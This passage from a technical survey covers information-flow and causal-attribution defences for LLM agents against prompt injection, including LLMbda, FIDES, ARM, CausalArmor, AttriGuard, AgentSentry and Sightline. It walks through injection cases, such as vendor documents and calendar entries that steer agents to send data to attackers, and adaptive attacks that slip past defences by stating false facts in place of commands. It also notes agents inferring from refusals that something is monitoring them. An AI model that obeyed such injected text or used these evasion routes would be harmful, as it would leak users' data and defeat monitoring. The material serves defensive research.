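Suppose the mail agent books a meeting in 80 percent of runs when the company's price is high and in 50 percent when it is low, and otherwise sends the same email. The distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. If Dana initially considers both prices equally likely, she can guess correctly from a single run at most 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A system with δ = 0.1 would have to prevent this behaviour.

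The definition compares two possible runs, but a provenance graph describes only one, so the graph alone cannot show whether a system meets the definition. Li and colleagues also point out that a finite number of observed runs cannot settle a claim about all contexts and output distributions. They use noninterference as a standard for assessing PACE but do not claim that PACE achieves it.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

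Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. The proof covers every program in the language, including programs that ask a model to write code and then run it. Each value has a label, and so does each conversation with a model. Three rules handle the model's hidden decisions:

- Sending a message to the model joins the message's label to the conversation's label.
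- If the model's response contains code, the code runs with the conversation's label as its control-point label.
- A program can fork a conversation, which means working in a temporary copy. When the work is done, the original conversation returns with its old label, and only the labelled result carries over.

The fork gives a model's decision something like the end of an if-statement. To handle the vendor's document, a program can fork the conversation, clear the copy, ask about the document there and discard the copy. The answer is still untrusted, but the main conversation becomes untrusted only if the program adds the answer to it. LLMbda also closes the gap that Fenton described by stopping a program that tries to add a message to a public conversation from inside a confidential branch.

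The theorem is slightly weaker than noninterference with δ = 0, because a secret may still affect whether the program finishes. Let μ and ν be the distributions of visible results for two different secrets. If some runs never finish, the probabilities in a distribution add up to less than one. The theorem guarantees that μ and ν are compatible, meaning that a single distribution ω exists, with a total of at most one, such that

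μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every result x.

The two distributions can therefore differ only in ways that runs without a result could account for. This gives a bound on the leak:

d(μ, ν) ≤ ½ × (the probability of not finishing under μ + the same probability under ν).

If every run finishes, the bound is zero, so the two distributions are identical. If 10 percent of runs fail to finish with one price and 30 percent with the other, the distance is at most 0.2.

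The proof assumes nothing about the model's good behaviour, so an attacker may fully control what it writes. It does rely on several other conditions:

- Someone has labelled the data sources correctly and put the necessary checks on sensitive tools.
- The tools and data sources are part of the LLMbda program. Garby and colleagues leave a fuller model of outside systems to future work.
- To connect the theorem to a real model, each response must follow a fixed probability distribution that depends on the conversation so far.
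- The integrity guarantee applies only if the program does not endorse untrusted data. Endorsement does not weaken the confidentiality guarantee.

Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The program that runs LLMbda agents is also written in Lean, and they proved that it follows the rules of the LLMbda language.

They also built an agent called Randori and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the model GPT-5.2 and no attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, while CaMeL completed 32 without its policy checks and 18 with them. Part of Randori's advantage comes from letting its model endorse specific data when it writes the plan, before it has read anything untrusted. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 runs with endorsement and 26 without, against 18 for CaMeL with its checks. The last two results have overlapping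 confidence intervals, and Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies.

Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The plan had endorsed the file, so the labels gave no reason to stop the payment.

### Why FIDES claims explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues chose a weaker property for FIDES, called explicit secrecy. It ignores how the agent came to take a particular sequence of steps and asks only whether those steps copy secret data into public places. Let g be the combined effect of the steps on stored data, and write d₁ =ₗ d₂ when two sets of data have the same public part. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every sequence the agent can take,

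if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

The rule at the start of this section has two possible sequences. One sends Dana a meeting request and the other sends a thank-you email. Each has the same public effect whatever the exact price, so the rule satisfies explicit secrecy. It fails noninterference because the price determines which sequence the program takes.

Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference is too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after a tool that might have read something secret. The company's agent could not write to Dana after reading the price list. Explicit secrecy allows the email if its contents pass the checks, but someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may learn a limited amount from it. TaintDroid made the same trade-off for phone apps.

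Such leaks can add up when an agent makes many choices in a run. Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are easy to exchange, and that leaks through control can then be efficient. This especially matters for agents because a model can easily turn what it has read into a series of tool choices. Costa and colleagues' proof also assumes that the model is deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, whereas LLMbda's theorem allows for random sampling.

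FIDES can block a call that untrusted text prompted, even if every argument came from the user, because its policies can require the decision itself to be trusted.

### Refused actions

Refusals are a difficult case because they can give the agent information even though the tool never ran. Suppose the mail agent asks to open an employee's personnel file, and the monitor refuses with a message saying that the file is confidential. The agent then emails an outsider that the company keeps a confidential file on that employee. The tool returned no data, so value matching finds nothing. An edge from the refusal message to the email would record the influence, but the policy would still allow the email unless the message had a restrictive label.

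Chinaei calls this pattern causality laundering and defines it by four conditions: the monitor refuses an action, a later action has an outside effect, no returned data connects the two, and the later action would have been different without the refusal. A log can establish the first two conditions, and a graph can help with the third. The fourth is counterfactual, and software outside the model cannot observe it directly.

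ARM therefore uses timing to approximate the fourth condition. It adds a Counterfactual edge from the refused call's node to the next tool call, whatever that call is, and blocks any proposed call that can be reached along a path containing such an edge.

Chinaei tested three scenarios, which involved the reformatted transfer request, the contact record with an untrusted address, and a refusal. The basic matching check allowed the final action in all three, while ARM blocked it each time. ARM's checks took less than a millisecond, which is negligible compared with a model call.

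The test involved no language model, so it does not show how often agents leak information through refusals or how often ARM blocks harmless work. However, Chinaei cites a separate study in which agents inferred from refusals alone that something was monitoring them, which makes this kind of influence plausible.

A refusal can leak a fact only if the decision to refuse, or the explanation, depended on that fact. In the refusal scenario, the agent tried to read a protected system file, and ARM refused because the file's path matched a protected pattern. The agent then tried to email someone that the file existed. But ARM had not checked whether the file was there, so the refusal could reveal that the path was protected but not that the file existed.

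#### The limits of timing

Because ARM bases the edge on timing alone, it can make two kinds of mistake. If the mail agent looks up the office's opening hours right after a refusal, ARM marks that harmless call as influenced. If the agent makes another call first and mentions the personnel file later, the later call may have no path from the refusal. Chinaei acknowledges both problems and suggests adjustable time windows as a possible refinement.

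Rules that block fewer harmless calls tend to miss more leaks. Taken literally, the published algorithm blocks the call after a refusal, records that block as another refusal, and draws a new edge to the following call. A single refusal could then stop the agent from using any tool for the rest of the session. Any exception that lets the agent continue, such as allowing calls that only read public data, also lets it put a harmless call between the refusal and the leak. Replaying the run without the refusal could test the refusal's influence more directly, but would require extra model calls.

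Another approach keeps the agent from learning anything useful from refusals. SPA checks a whole plan using the labels and the policy before it reads the data the plan will process. If the plan fails the check, the planner doesn't learn why and can't revise it. This prevents the refusal from influencing a second plan, but even a small mistake makes the whole plan fail.

Randori keeps the ability to retry by letting the agent practise first. The model writes a plan and runs it against an artificial copy of the tools and data, revising it after each error. These errors cannot reveal the company's real data because the practice run does not use any. The agent then runs the finished plan on the real data. The plan can still fail during this run because practice does not catch violations of the flow rules, and whether it fails may depend on a secret. LLMbda's theorem explicitly allows for this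 leak, since it treats a run stopped by the policy as unfinished.

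## Testing influence by changing inputs and running again

Replaying a run without a refusal is one example of a re-run test, in which engineers remove or change an input, run the model again and see whether its action changes. Suppose a single agent now does all the work in the example, so that the user's request, the vendor's document and the price list share one context window. In the attacked run, the agent proposes an email to the attacker's address. To test whether the vendor's document led to that address, the engineers disconnect the email tool so that nothing leaves the company, then run the same step 20 times with the document and 20 times without it. If the agent proposes the attacker's address in 18 of the runs with the document and 1 of the runs without it, the document's estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

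In general, the effect of an input x on an action a in a context C is

P(a given C) − P(a given C without x).

This test estimates how much difference the document made, which a may-depend edge does not. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas activation patching changes values inside the model. But the estimate applies only to the model, context and input change tested. Regenerating an answer from a subset of inputs also runs the model again, but it replaces the original answer, while a re-run test assesses the original action.

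### Random removals in ContextCite

Testing every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical, since even ten documents have 1,024 possible subsets. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) tried a random sample of combinations instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the context into parts, such as sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of the parts, and repeat this with other selections.
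3. For each selection, measure the probability p that the model gives to its original answer.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the parts that remain.

The linear model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is 1 if part i remains and 0 if it does not. A large positive weight wᵢ means that part i made the answer more likely. The fitting method favours solutions in which most weights are zero, on the assumption that only a few parts matter, and this keeps the number of runs manageable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed using the weights to find the passages behind a statement, and also to detect poisoned text. Later systems use the same idea of removal to decide whether an agent may act.

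### Comparing tool results with the user's request

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use a simpler scheme that removes one item at a time. Their system acts only when an agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file. It then measures the influence of the user's request and of each tool result on the proposed action Y. The influence of an item X is

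Δ(X) = log P(Y given C) − log P(Y given C without X).

Suppose the attacked email has a probability of 0.60 in the full context, 0.50 without the user's request and 0.03 without the vendor's document. With natural logarithms, the request scores 0.18 and the document scores 3.00. CausalArmor divides each score by the number of tokens in the action, so that the same margin suits short and long calls. It then flags any tool result whose score exceeds the request's score minus a margin τ, which is zero by default. In this example, it flags the document.

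Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities this test needs. CausalArmor therefore gets them from a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, which scores the agent's proposed action in each version of the context. With n tool results there are n + 2 versions: the full context, one without the request, and n that each leave out one tool result. The small model scores them all in a single batch.

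If CausalArmor flags a tool result, another model rewrites it to remove instructions. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the original result, because the agent may already have accepted the attacker's instruction there. The agent then proposes a new action, and the published algorithm runs it without another test. In Kim and colleagues' tests, leaving the old reasoning in place raised the average attack success rate from 0.29 to 1.75 percent.

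Tests of CausalArmor on AgentDojo used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, with three attack templates. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 2.3 to 32.5 percent of cases, depending on the model and template. With CausalArmor, the rate never exceeded 0.62 percent. When there were no attacks, adding CausalArmor raised task completion slightly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but lowered it from 89.4 to 82.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 92.8 to 86.6 percent with Gemini 3 Pro.

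Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the risk. If a run has T steps and there are m malicious actions to choose from, the probability that the agent takes any of them is at most

T × m × e^(−(β + γ)).

β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action once the suspicious text is gone, and γ measures how much the cleaned text favours the right action over a malicious one. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 5, the limit is about 34 percent, so it gives little assurance unless the margins are large. The derivation also assumes that the cleaning works, which is what an attacker would mainly try to prevent.

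A high score does not always indicate an attack. In the benign run, the email repeats details from the vendor's document, and the model would almost never write the same text without reading it. The document could therefore score higher than the user's request, even though the user asked for this summary. That would be a false alarm, but the harm might be small because CausalArmor would clean the document rather than block the email.

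### Keeping the facts and weakening the instructions

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, address this problem by keeping the facts in tool results and changing only the wording that might steer the agent. AttriGuard tests each proposed tool call separately:

1. A second model rewrites the tool results. It turns structured data that resembles a tool call into ordinary sentences, and turns instructions into reports of what the text says. "Send the prices to this address" might become "The text states that the prices should go to this address."
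2. The agent repeats the current step with the rewritten results. Its earlier actions stay exactly as they were, because small differences in planning could otherwise add up and change the call for unrelated reasons.
3. AttriGuard compares the original call with the new ones. It runs the call if the tool and arguments match, and blocks it if the agent no longer calls that tool. If only the arguments differ, a model judges whether the original call fits the user's task.

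In the attacked run, the agent would probably call send_email both times, because the user asked for an email. The outcome would then depend on whether the judge flagged the attacker's address.

Each step with a tool call needs one more run of the agent, a rewrite of any new tool results, and sometimes a call to the judge. He and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. None of the four standard attack types succeeded with any of these models. The tests excluded attacks that only changed the agent's text, and tasks in which the user had let outside content fully determine the action. Without attacks, task completion rose from 57.6 to 67.4 percent with Gemini but fell from 59.8 to 54.4 percent with Llama.

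The defense's success depends on how much the second model rewrites the results. When it only turned structured data into sentences, 12.2 percent of attacks of one type succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini. Adding the second kind of rewriting reduced this to zero. Letting the agent act directly on the rewritten results also stopped every attack, but the share of tasks it completed without attacks fell from 70.6 to 61.8 percent. Rewriting loses useful detail, so AttriGuard uses the rewritten results only for the test and the originals for the agent's work.

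### Four runs after a tool result

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, describe a system unrelated to the similarly named Agent-Sentry, which asks agents to report their sources. AgentSentry tests the agent at each tool-return boundary, the point where a tool result has entered the context but the agent has not yet acted on it. It can run the agent under four conditions:

| | Tool result as received | Tool result with suspected instructions removed |
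|---|---|---|
| User's request | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| Fixed audit question | Run 3 | Run 4 |

The audit question is whether the tool result contains any attempt to control the agent. If the model answers yes, it must quote the text and state the action the text would lead to. Ordinary software then deletes the quoted passages from the tool result, which produces the cleaned version for runs 2 and 4.

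The main rule raises an alarm if the agent's proposed action from run 1 disappears in run 2 and the action that the audit exposed in run 3 disappears in run 4. Actions match only if they use the same tools with the same arguments. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned result. AgentSentry then allows only actions that the policy permits and whose sensitive arguments are supported by the request or the remaining evidence.

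In one AgentDojo case, a user asked the agent to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained instructions to forward the user's unread emails to an attacker. The audit revealed these instructions after the first tool result. The agent next proposed to look up a contact and create the calendar event. AgentSentry let both actions run because the agent still proposed them with the instructions removed. The agent then proposed to read the unread emails, but it no longer did so when AgentSentry removed the instructions. AgentSentry therefore blocked that action, and the agent finished scheduling the lunch.

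Two more rules cover slower attacks. One checks for a shift in influence from the user's request to the tool results over three consecutive boundaries. The other checks whether the agent proposes an action that an earlier audit had already exposed.

AgentSentry can reuse some runs, so it does not always need four new model calls. On AgentDojo's office tasks with Qwen3-Max, the average number of calls rose from 4.5 to 9.6 under attack. Across all the benign tasks, it rose from 4.5 to 8.0. None of the 949 attacks on each of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max succeeded, but the 95 percent confidence interval includes true success rates of up to 0.39 percent on cases like these. AgentSentry intervened unnecessarily in 2 to 5 percent of benign tasks.

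Zhang and colleagues also tested the two rival systems, CausalArmor and AttriGuard, and got much worse results than their developers had reported. On average, attacks succeeded about 12 to 13 percent of the time against CausalArmor and between 1.5 and 7.3 percent against AttriGuard. CausalArmor intervened in 45 to 66 percent of benign tasks, which fits the concern that ordinary summaries depend heavily on their sources. But the agent models and the mix of attacks were different than in the developers' tests, and researchers may tune their own system more carefully than a competitor's. Still, the results show that a near-zero rate in one set-up may not carry over to another.

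### Testing a sink after the run

When auditing a finished run, NeuroTaint tests for hidden influence on a sink only if it finds no trace of a source in the call's arguments. It replaces one source at a time with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and keeps the rest of the context.

Cai and colleagues give a prompt for this test in which a language model reads descriptions of both contexts and predicts whether the agent would still make the same call. Such a prediction is weaker evidence than actually running the agent again. One of their examples, however, does describe querying the agent again. The model also outputs a confidence value, but nobody has calibrated it against how often the model is right.

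Each source needs one extra query, averaging 457 tokens. Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, in scenarios they had written and labelled in advance. It detected 37 of the 40 cases in which a source influenced a call without leaving text in it, while the baseline, FIDES, detected 17. All 40 cases contained real influence, so they can show missed detections but not false alarms. NeuroTaint's overall accuracy takes false alarms into account.

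### Attackers who adapt to the test

Tests that use standard attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can reword the attack after each failure. The three systems that block attacks faced different kinds of adaptive attacker.

| System | Attacker | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | A model that read the conversation and could rewrite a shop's product database | 3.65% over 115 tasks, each run five times |
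| AttriGuard | A model that knew the defence and had up to 200 tries per case | 4 of 61 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6 of 61 with Llama 3.3 70B |
| AgentSentry | Attacks designed to target its replay, cleaning and final checks | 2 of the 19 that worked without a defence |

CausalArmor's result comes from DoomArena, a benchmark in which 88.9 percent of attacks succeeded against an undefended Gemini 3 Pro. The attacker there adapted to the conversation but not to the defence, which made it easier to withstand than one that adapts to both. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew which small model calculates the scores could practise against it, and advise keeping the model's identity secret.

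The attacker in He et al. received a description of AttriGuard and information about which calls it had blocked. It tried telling the rewriting model to leave its text unchanged, but this did not work. Raising the limit from 200 to 500 tries on Gemini produced no further successes. Every successful attack had the same goal of making the agent visit a certain website. The attacker had removed all the commands and left a hint that more information was available there. An agent looking for information might follow such a hint for legitimate reasons, so the visit passed AttriGuard's test.

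Both successful attacks on AgentSentry also avoided commands by presenting a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so AgentSentry had no instruction to remove. The vendor's document could do the same by listing the attacker's address as its sales contact. If the user had asked the agent to email the contact named in the offer, a re-run test could not reveal that the address was false.

Longer attacks were harder for AgentSentry to stop. Of 96 attacks that used delayed instructions, poisoned memory or instructions spread over several documents, 11 succeeded. In 48 of the 96, the attacker tried to make the agent collect too much data before sending an otherwise legitimate message. Seven of those 48 succeeded, but 43 did when Zhang and colleagues switched off the rule that looks for gradual shifts.

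### When two documents have the same effect

Removing one item at a time can miss an item's influence if another item has the same effect. Suppose the vendor's document and a second document both tell the agent to email the prices to the attacker. The agent proposes this email with probability 0.90 if at least one of the documents is present, and 0.05 if neither is.

Removing only the vendor's document or only the second document changes nothing, because the other still contains the instruction. Each document therefore receives a score of zero, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.85.

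The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint effect, avoids this result. It considers every order in which the documents could enter the context and averages the change that each one makes. The vendor's document raises the probability by 0.85 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second. Its share is therefore

½ × (0.90 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.90) = 0.425.

The second document gets the same share, and the two add up to 0.85.

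ContextCite's linear model would also divide the credit equally. If all four combinations are equally common in the sample, a plain least-squares fit gives each document a weight of about 2.57. But the fitted model predicts a probability of 0.71 with one document and 0.97 with both, while the true value is 0.90 in both cases. Because a second document always adds as much as the first in a linear model, it cannot represent a case where either document is enough on its own.

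Shapley values can also fail to distinguish different kinds of influence. Suppose instead that each document contains half of the instruction, so that the probability is 0.90 with both and 0.05 otherwise. The documents' equal shares are the same as before. Removing one document from the full context and adding one to a context that has neither are simpler tests that together distinguish the two cases.

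| | Effect of removing one | Effect of adding one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either document is enough | 0 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| The agent needs both | 0.85 | 0 | 0.425 |

Duplicates could cause CausalArmor to miss an attack. If two duplicate documents both score zero and the user's request has a small positive score, neither document's score exceeds the request's at the default margin, so neither is flagged. A larger margin would flag both, but would also flag more harmless results. Kim and colleagues argue that an attack usually needs one decisive passage to trigger the action, and that it is difficult to spread its influence evenly. Their argument applies to an instruction split into pieces, but an attacker can easily repeat a complete instruction. For future work, they suggest testing groups of items, possibly with approximate Shapley values.

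NeuroTaint also replaces one source at a time, so it could miss duplicates for the same reason. AttriGuard rewrites all the tool results together, which prevents one copy from hiding the effect of another, but its test does not show which document was responsible.

### What replaces the removed text

The result of a re-run also depends on what replaces the original text. If engineers delete a tool result, the context may contain a request to read a file with no answer after it. The agent might request the file again or report an error, so its action would change because of the gap, even if the file's content had made no difference. Removing the user's request, as CausalArmor does to measure the request's influence, produces an even stranger context.

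Replacing an input with a placeholder avoids leaving a gap but adds new information. If "No relevant information found" replaces the vendor's document, the agent has nothing to summarise and may not send any email. The test would then show that the email depended on the document, which is also true in the benign run.

The replacement therefore determines what the test measures. Removing the whole document tests whether the action depended on anything in it, while removing or weakening only the instructions tests whether the action depended on them. The second test is usually more useful for finding an injection, but it relies on a model to separate instructions from facts, the same distinction the agent failed to make. When Zhang and colleagues replaced AgentSentry's audit question with lighter changes to the prompt, about 20 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with none for the full system.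 With the lighter changes, AgentSentry found fewer of the instructions, so it often had nothing to remove.

Engineers can check for such effects by trying several replacements, such as a real offer from another vendor in place of the vendor's document. They can also make a similar change to a passage that should not matter. If the action changes just as often after that edit, the original result is weak evidence that the document influenced the action.

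### How many re-runs are enough

Random sampling limits what a few re-runs can show. If an action has probability p and engineers estimate it from n independent runs, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

If the agent takes an action with probability p = 0.5, an estimate of p from 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.11. A test compares two such estimates, one with the input and one without, and the standard error of their difference is about 0.16. A measured difference of 0.3 could therefore be due to chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, or 80 in each condition.

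The blocking systems cannot do this many reruns. AttriGuard repeats each step once, and AgentSentry uses one run for each condition, so their tests show only whether the action reappeared. Both use settings that reduce random variation, but He and colleagues still saw some differences between runs, which they attribute mainly to changes on the model provider's side. CausalArmor has no sampling error because it reads probabilities directly, but those probabilities come from a different model.

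Small error rates add up over a long task. If each legitimate call passes its test with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all the calls in an 18-call task pass only about 40 percent of the time. Some of AgentDojo's travel tasks need that many calls. In those tasks, AttriGuard reduced Llama's completion rate by about 20 percent, which He and colleagues attribute to the model's unstable behaviour over long sequences. They suggest asking the user about suspicious calls instead of blocking them.

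### Why tested edges do not form reliable chains

Counterfactual dependence is not transitive. If B depends on A, and C depends on B, C may still not depend on A. So even if every edge on a path through a provenance graph shows an effect when tested separately, the action at the end may not depend on the source at the start. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock (2001) discusses a well-known example in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking, but would have survived if there had been no boulder.

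The same can happen between agents. Suppose the vendor's document contains the attacker's address and an instruction to use it. The reader agent passes the address on in its summary, but also notices the instruction and sends the mail agent a separate warning. The mail agent heeds the warning and writes to Dana. Three tests would give these results:

- Without the instruction and the address in the vendor's document, the reader sends no warning.
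- Without the warning, but with the address still in the summary, the mail agent writes to the attacker.
- Without the instruction and the address in the vendor's document, the mail agent still writes to Dana.

The first two tests support an edge from the attacker's text to the warning and another from the warning to Dana's address. Joining these edges would suggest that the email went to Dana because of the attack, but the third test contradicts this.

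A chain can also fail even when all the influence passes through the middle event. Suppose the price list changes the wording of the summary, and the mail agent sends an email whenever it receives any summary. The summary's wording depends on the price list, and the email depends on whether a summary arrives, but the agent would have sent the email without the price list.

Joseph Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to Be Transitive* (2016) gives conditions that rule out both problems. Simple dependence carries over from A through B to C if every route from A to C passes through B, and if changing A can give B any of its possible values. The warning fails the first condition because the address also reaches the mail agent by another route. The price list fails the second because changing it alters the summary but never prevents it. Agents will often fail both conditions because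 they read many inputs and their messages can vary in many ways.

The test can also miss real influence. If two reader agents each pass the same hidden instruction to the mail agent, removing either message alone changes nothing. Neither final edge passes its test, so the chain appears broken. Yet removing the instruction from the vendor's document would remove both copies and stop the attack.

Even where dependence does carry over, each test can miss a real link. If a chain has six links and each test independently detects its link with probability 0.95, engineers find the whole chain about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶). At 0.99 per link, they find it about 94 percent of the time.

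May-depend edges avoid this problem. If the graph has an edge for every possible direct influence, any influence of the vendor's document on the email must follow a path between them, so if there is no path, the document cannot have influenced the email. But a path shows only that influence was possible.

Engineers can combine the two kinds of edge by using may-depend edges to list the possible sources of an action, then testing each source directly against the action instead of testing the links one by one. To test the vendor's document in the original example, they would change it and run both the reader agent and the mail agent again. This test covers any influence that passes through the summary, but the new run may soon differ from the old one. For example, the reader might ask for a file that no agent opened in the old run, and the recorded tool results would not contain it.

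AttriGuard avoids such differences by keeping the agent's earlier actions fixed, but its test misses any influence that passed through those actions. If the vendor's document led the agent to open the price list, that request stays in the history when the agent repeats a later step. Finding no effect is therefore not enough reason to delete a may-depend edge. The influence may have passed through actions that the test kept fixed, a duplicate may have hidden it, or there may have been too few runs to detect it.

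## Tracing influence inside the model

A re-run test shows only a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can also record every value the model computes in between. Software could pass source labels from one of these values to the next, as TaintDroid did with program variables, but almost every output would soon be labeled with almost every source.

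### How labels mix

Most LLMs are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each token in the context window and updates these states in a series of layers. In each layer, attention updates each token's state using information from that token and earlier ones. The rest of the layer processes each token's state separately, so only attention moves information between tokens in a standard transformer.

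A layer contains several attention heads, which read in parallel. A head at position t computes a weighted sum,

oₜ = aₜ₁v₁ + aₜ₂v₂ + … + aₜₜvₜ,

where vᵢ is what the head reads from position i, and aₜᵢ is the attention weight on that position. The weights add up to one, and the formula behind them never gives exactly zero to a position that the head can read. Under the join rule, oₜ therefore receives the labels of all the positions up to t.

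Suppose an agent's context held only five tokens. The last, "To:", comes from a trusted email template, and the model is about to write the recipient. Some models restrict attention in certain layers to a window of recent positions, so the table also shows a very narrow window, in which each position attends only to itself and the one before it.

| Token and source | Label at the start | After one layer, full attention | After one layer, narrow window | After two layers, narrow window |
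|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Email" (user) | trusted, public | trusted, public | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| "Dana" (user) | trusted, public | trusted, public | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| "discount" (vendor's document) | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| "4180" (price list) | trusted, confidential | untrusted, confidential | untrusted, confidential | untrusted, confidential |
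| "To:" (template) | trusted, public | untrusted, confidential | trusted, confidential | untrusted, confidential |

With full attention, the last position has both restrictions after one layer. The narrow window delays this by only one layer, and real models have dozens of layers. Anything the model writes next is untrusted and confidential, even if it only copies "Dana".

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such labels are unnecessary. They collected prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories, had a model fill in plausible inputs, and ran the prompts on four open models. Three other LLMs judged whether each input was used, meaning that the output reflected its content or that it determined a decision. They judged between 12 and 14 percent of the inputs unused, so the join rule was right about most inputs in these single calls. An agent that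 has collected many documents over a long run may use a smaller share of them for its next action.

### Attention weights and routes

Xu and colleagues prove that attention weights, which measure how strongly one position attends to another, can overstate or understate influence when used as provenance edges. A head can put nearly all its weight on the price list and then discard that information, or a second head can cancel its contribution. An input can also be decisive despite a tiny weight. For example, if a head attends to the price only when the price is high, its weight in a run with a low price might be a few billionths, yet a high price would have changed the mail agent's choice. This resembles the implicit flow through a branch that a program did not take.

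The second problem did not appear in their data. At least 11 of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-8B gave a weight of 0.01 or more to every input that the output used. But the prompts were ordinary, and an attacker who can choose the text might find exceptions.

Attention has a mixed record as a security signal. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of RTBAS's attention screener on AgentDojo runs from six models. They checked whether injected text ranked higher among the influences on an action when the attack succeeded than when it failed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. With the five highest-ranked tokens, attention scored 0.56 and their method scored 0.75. With the top fifty, the scores were 0.84 and 0.91.

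Sightline records how much each attention head attends to each input as the model writes its output, then uses a simple statistical model, trained on labelled examples, to predict whether the output used that input. Xu and colleagues scored it by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for used and unused inputs so that the rarer unused ones count equally. Sightline scored between 81 and 87 on the four models, compared with 73 to 74 for their version of RTBAS. Averaging the heads in each layer lowered the score by 7 to 14 points, because heads differ in what they do with the text they attend to.

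Information can also travel in several hops, for instance from the price list to a word in the middle of the context and from there to the output. In *Information Flow Routes* (2024), Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita traced such paths through language models. Xu and colleagues turn the idea into an upper limit. Let θᵢ be the limit on a source's influence at position i in one layer. In simplified form, the limit at position t in the next layer is

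θₜ′ = Λ × θₜ + ρ × (the sum over earlier positions i and all heads of aₜᵢ × cₜᵢ × θᵢ).

Λ, ρ and cₜᵢ bound how much the model's other operations can amplify a change. If no attention route connects a source to an output, the limit on the source's influence is zero. A small change to the source then has no direct effect on the output, which would justify removing the edge between them. But with full attention a route always exists, so the limit is rarely zero.

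Some newer models also replace most of their attention layers with state-space layers, which carry a running summary from one position to the next. A token can erase earlier material from this summary even if no later position reads that token. Of the four models in the Sightline tests, Sightline was least accurate on Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which has only 4 attention layers out of 42.

### Gradients and confident answers

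Gradient attribution measures how fast an output's probability changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. A word cannot change by a tiny amount, so the method changes the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input.

Its main weakness appears when the model is confident. Suppose the mail agent chooses between a meeting and an email. Let u be 1 if the price list shows a high price and −1 if it shows a low one, and let the probability of a meeting be

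p = 1 / (1 + e^(−20u)).

The gradient of log p with respect to u is 20 × (1 − p). When the price is high, p is almost exactly 1 and the gradient is about 0.00000004. The price list therefore appears to have almost no influence, even though the agent would almost certainly send the email instead if the price were low. Xu and colleagues use an example of this form to show that a gradient near zero does not rule out influence.

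The factor 1 − p appears in gradient methods generally, and confident outputs are common. For one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B assigned more than 99 percent of the probability to the chosen token. On the most confident fifth of outputs, a version of the GIF method scored an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75, depending on the model, while Sightline scored 0.91 to 0.96. Removing the input would reveal the influence in the price example, but removal is less accurate when the prompt repeats the input. With two extra copies in the prompt, the AUROC of removal fell to between 0.54 and 0.69, while Sightline stayed at 0.99 or above.

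The two teams' results for GIF on AgentDojo are hard to reconcile. Štorek and colleagues found that it performed strongly, whereas Xu and colleagues found that it detected executed attacks less well than Sightline. Both teams included runs by Qwen3-8B, but Štorek and colleagues scored whole runs, while Xu and colleagues scored individual tool calls and used their own implementation of GIF.

### Attribution graphs

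Attention and gradients give a score for each input but do not show what the model did with it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced circuit tracing, an attempt to reconstruct the intermediate steps. *WASD* (2026) describes the first step as building a replacement model, which swaps some of the original model's parts for more interpretable ones trained to imitate their computation.

Running the replacement on a prompt produces an attribution graph. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) lists three kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, internal features active at a particular layer and position, and candidates for the next token. The weight of each edge estimates how much one node contributed to another. In the example, a path might run from "contact" in the vendor's document, through a feature that responds to email addresses,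 to the first token of the attacker's address.

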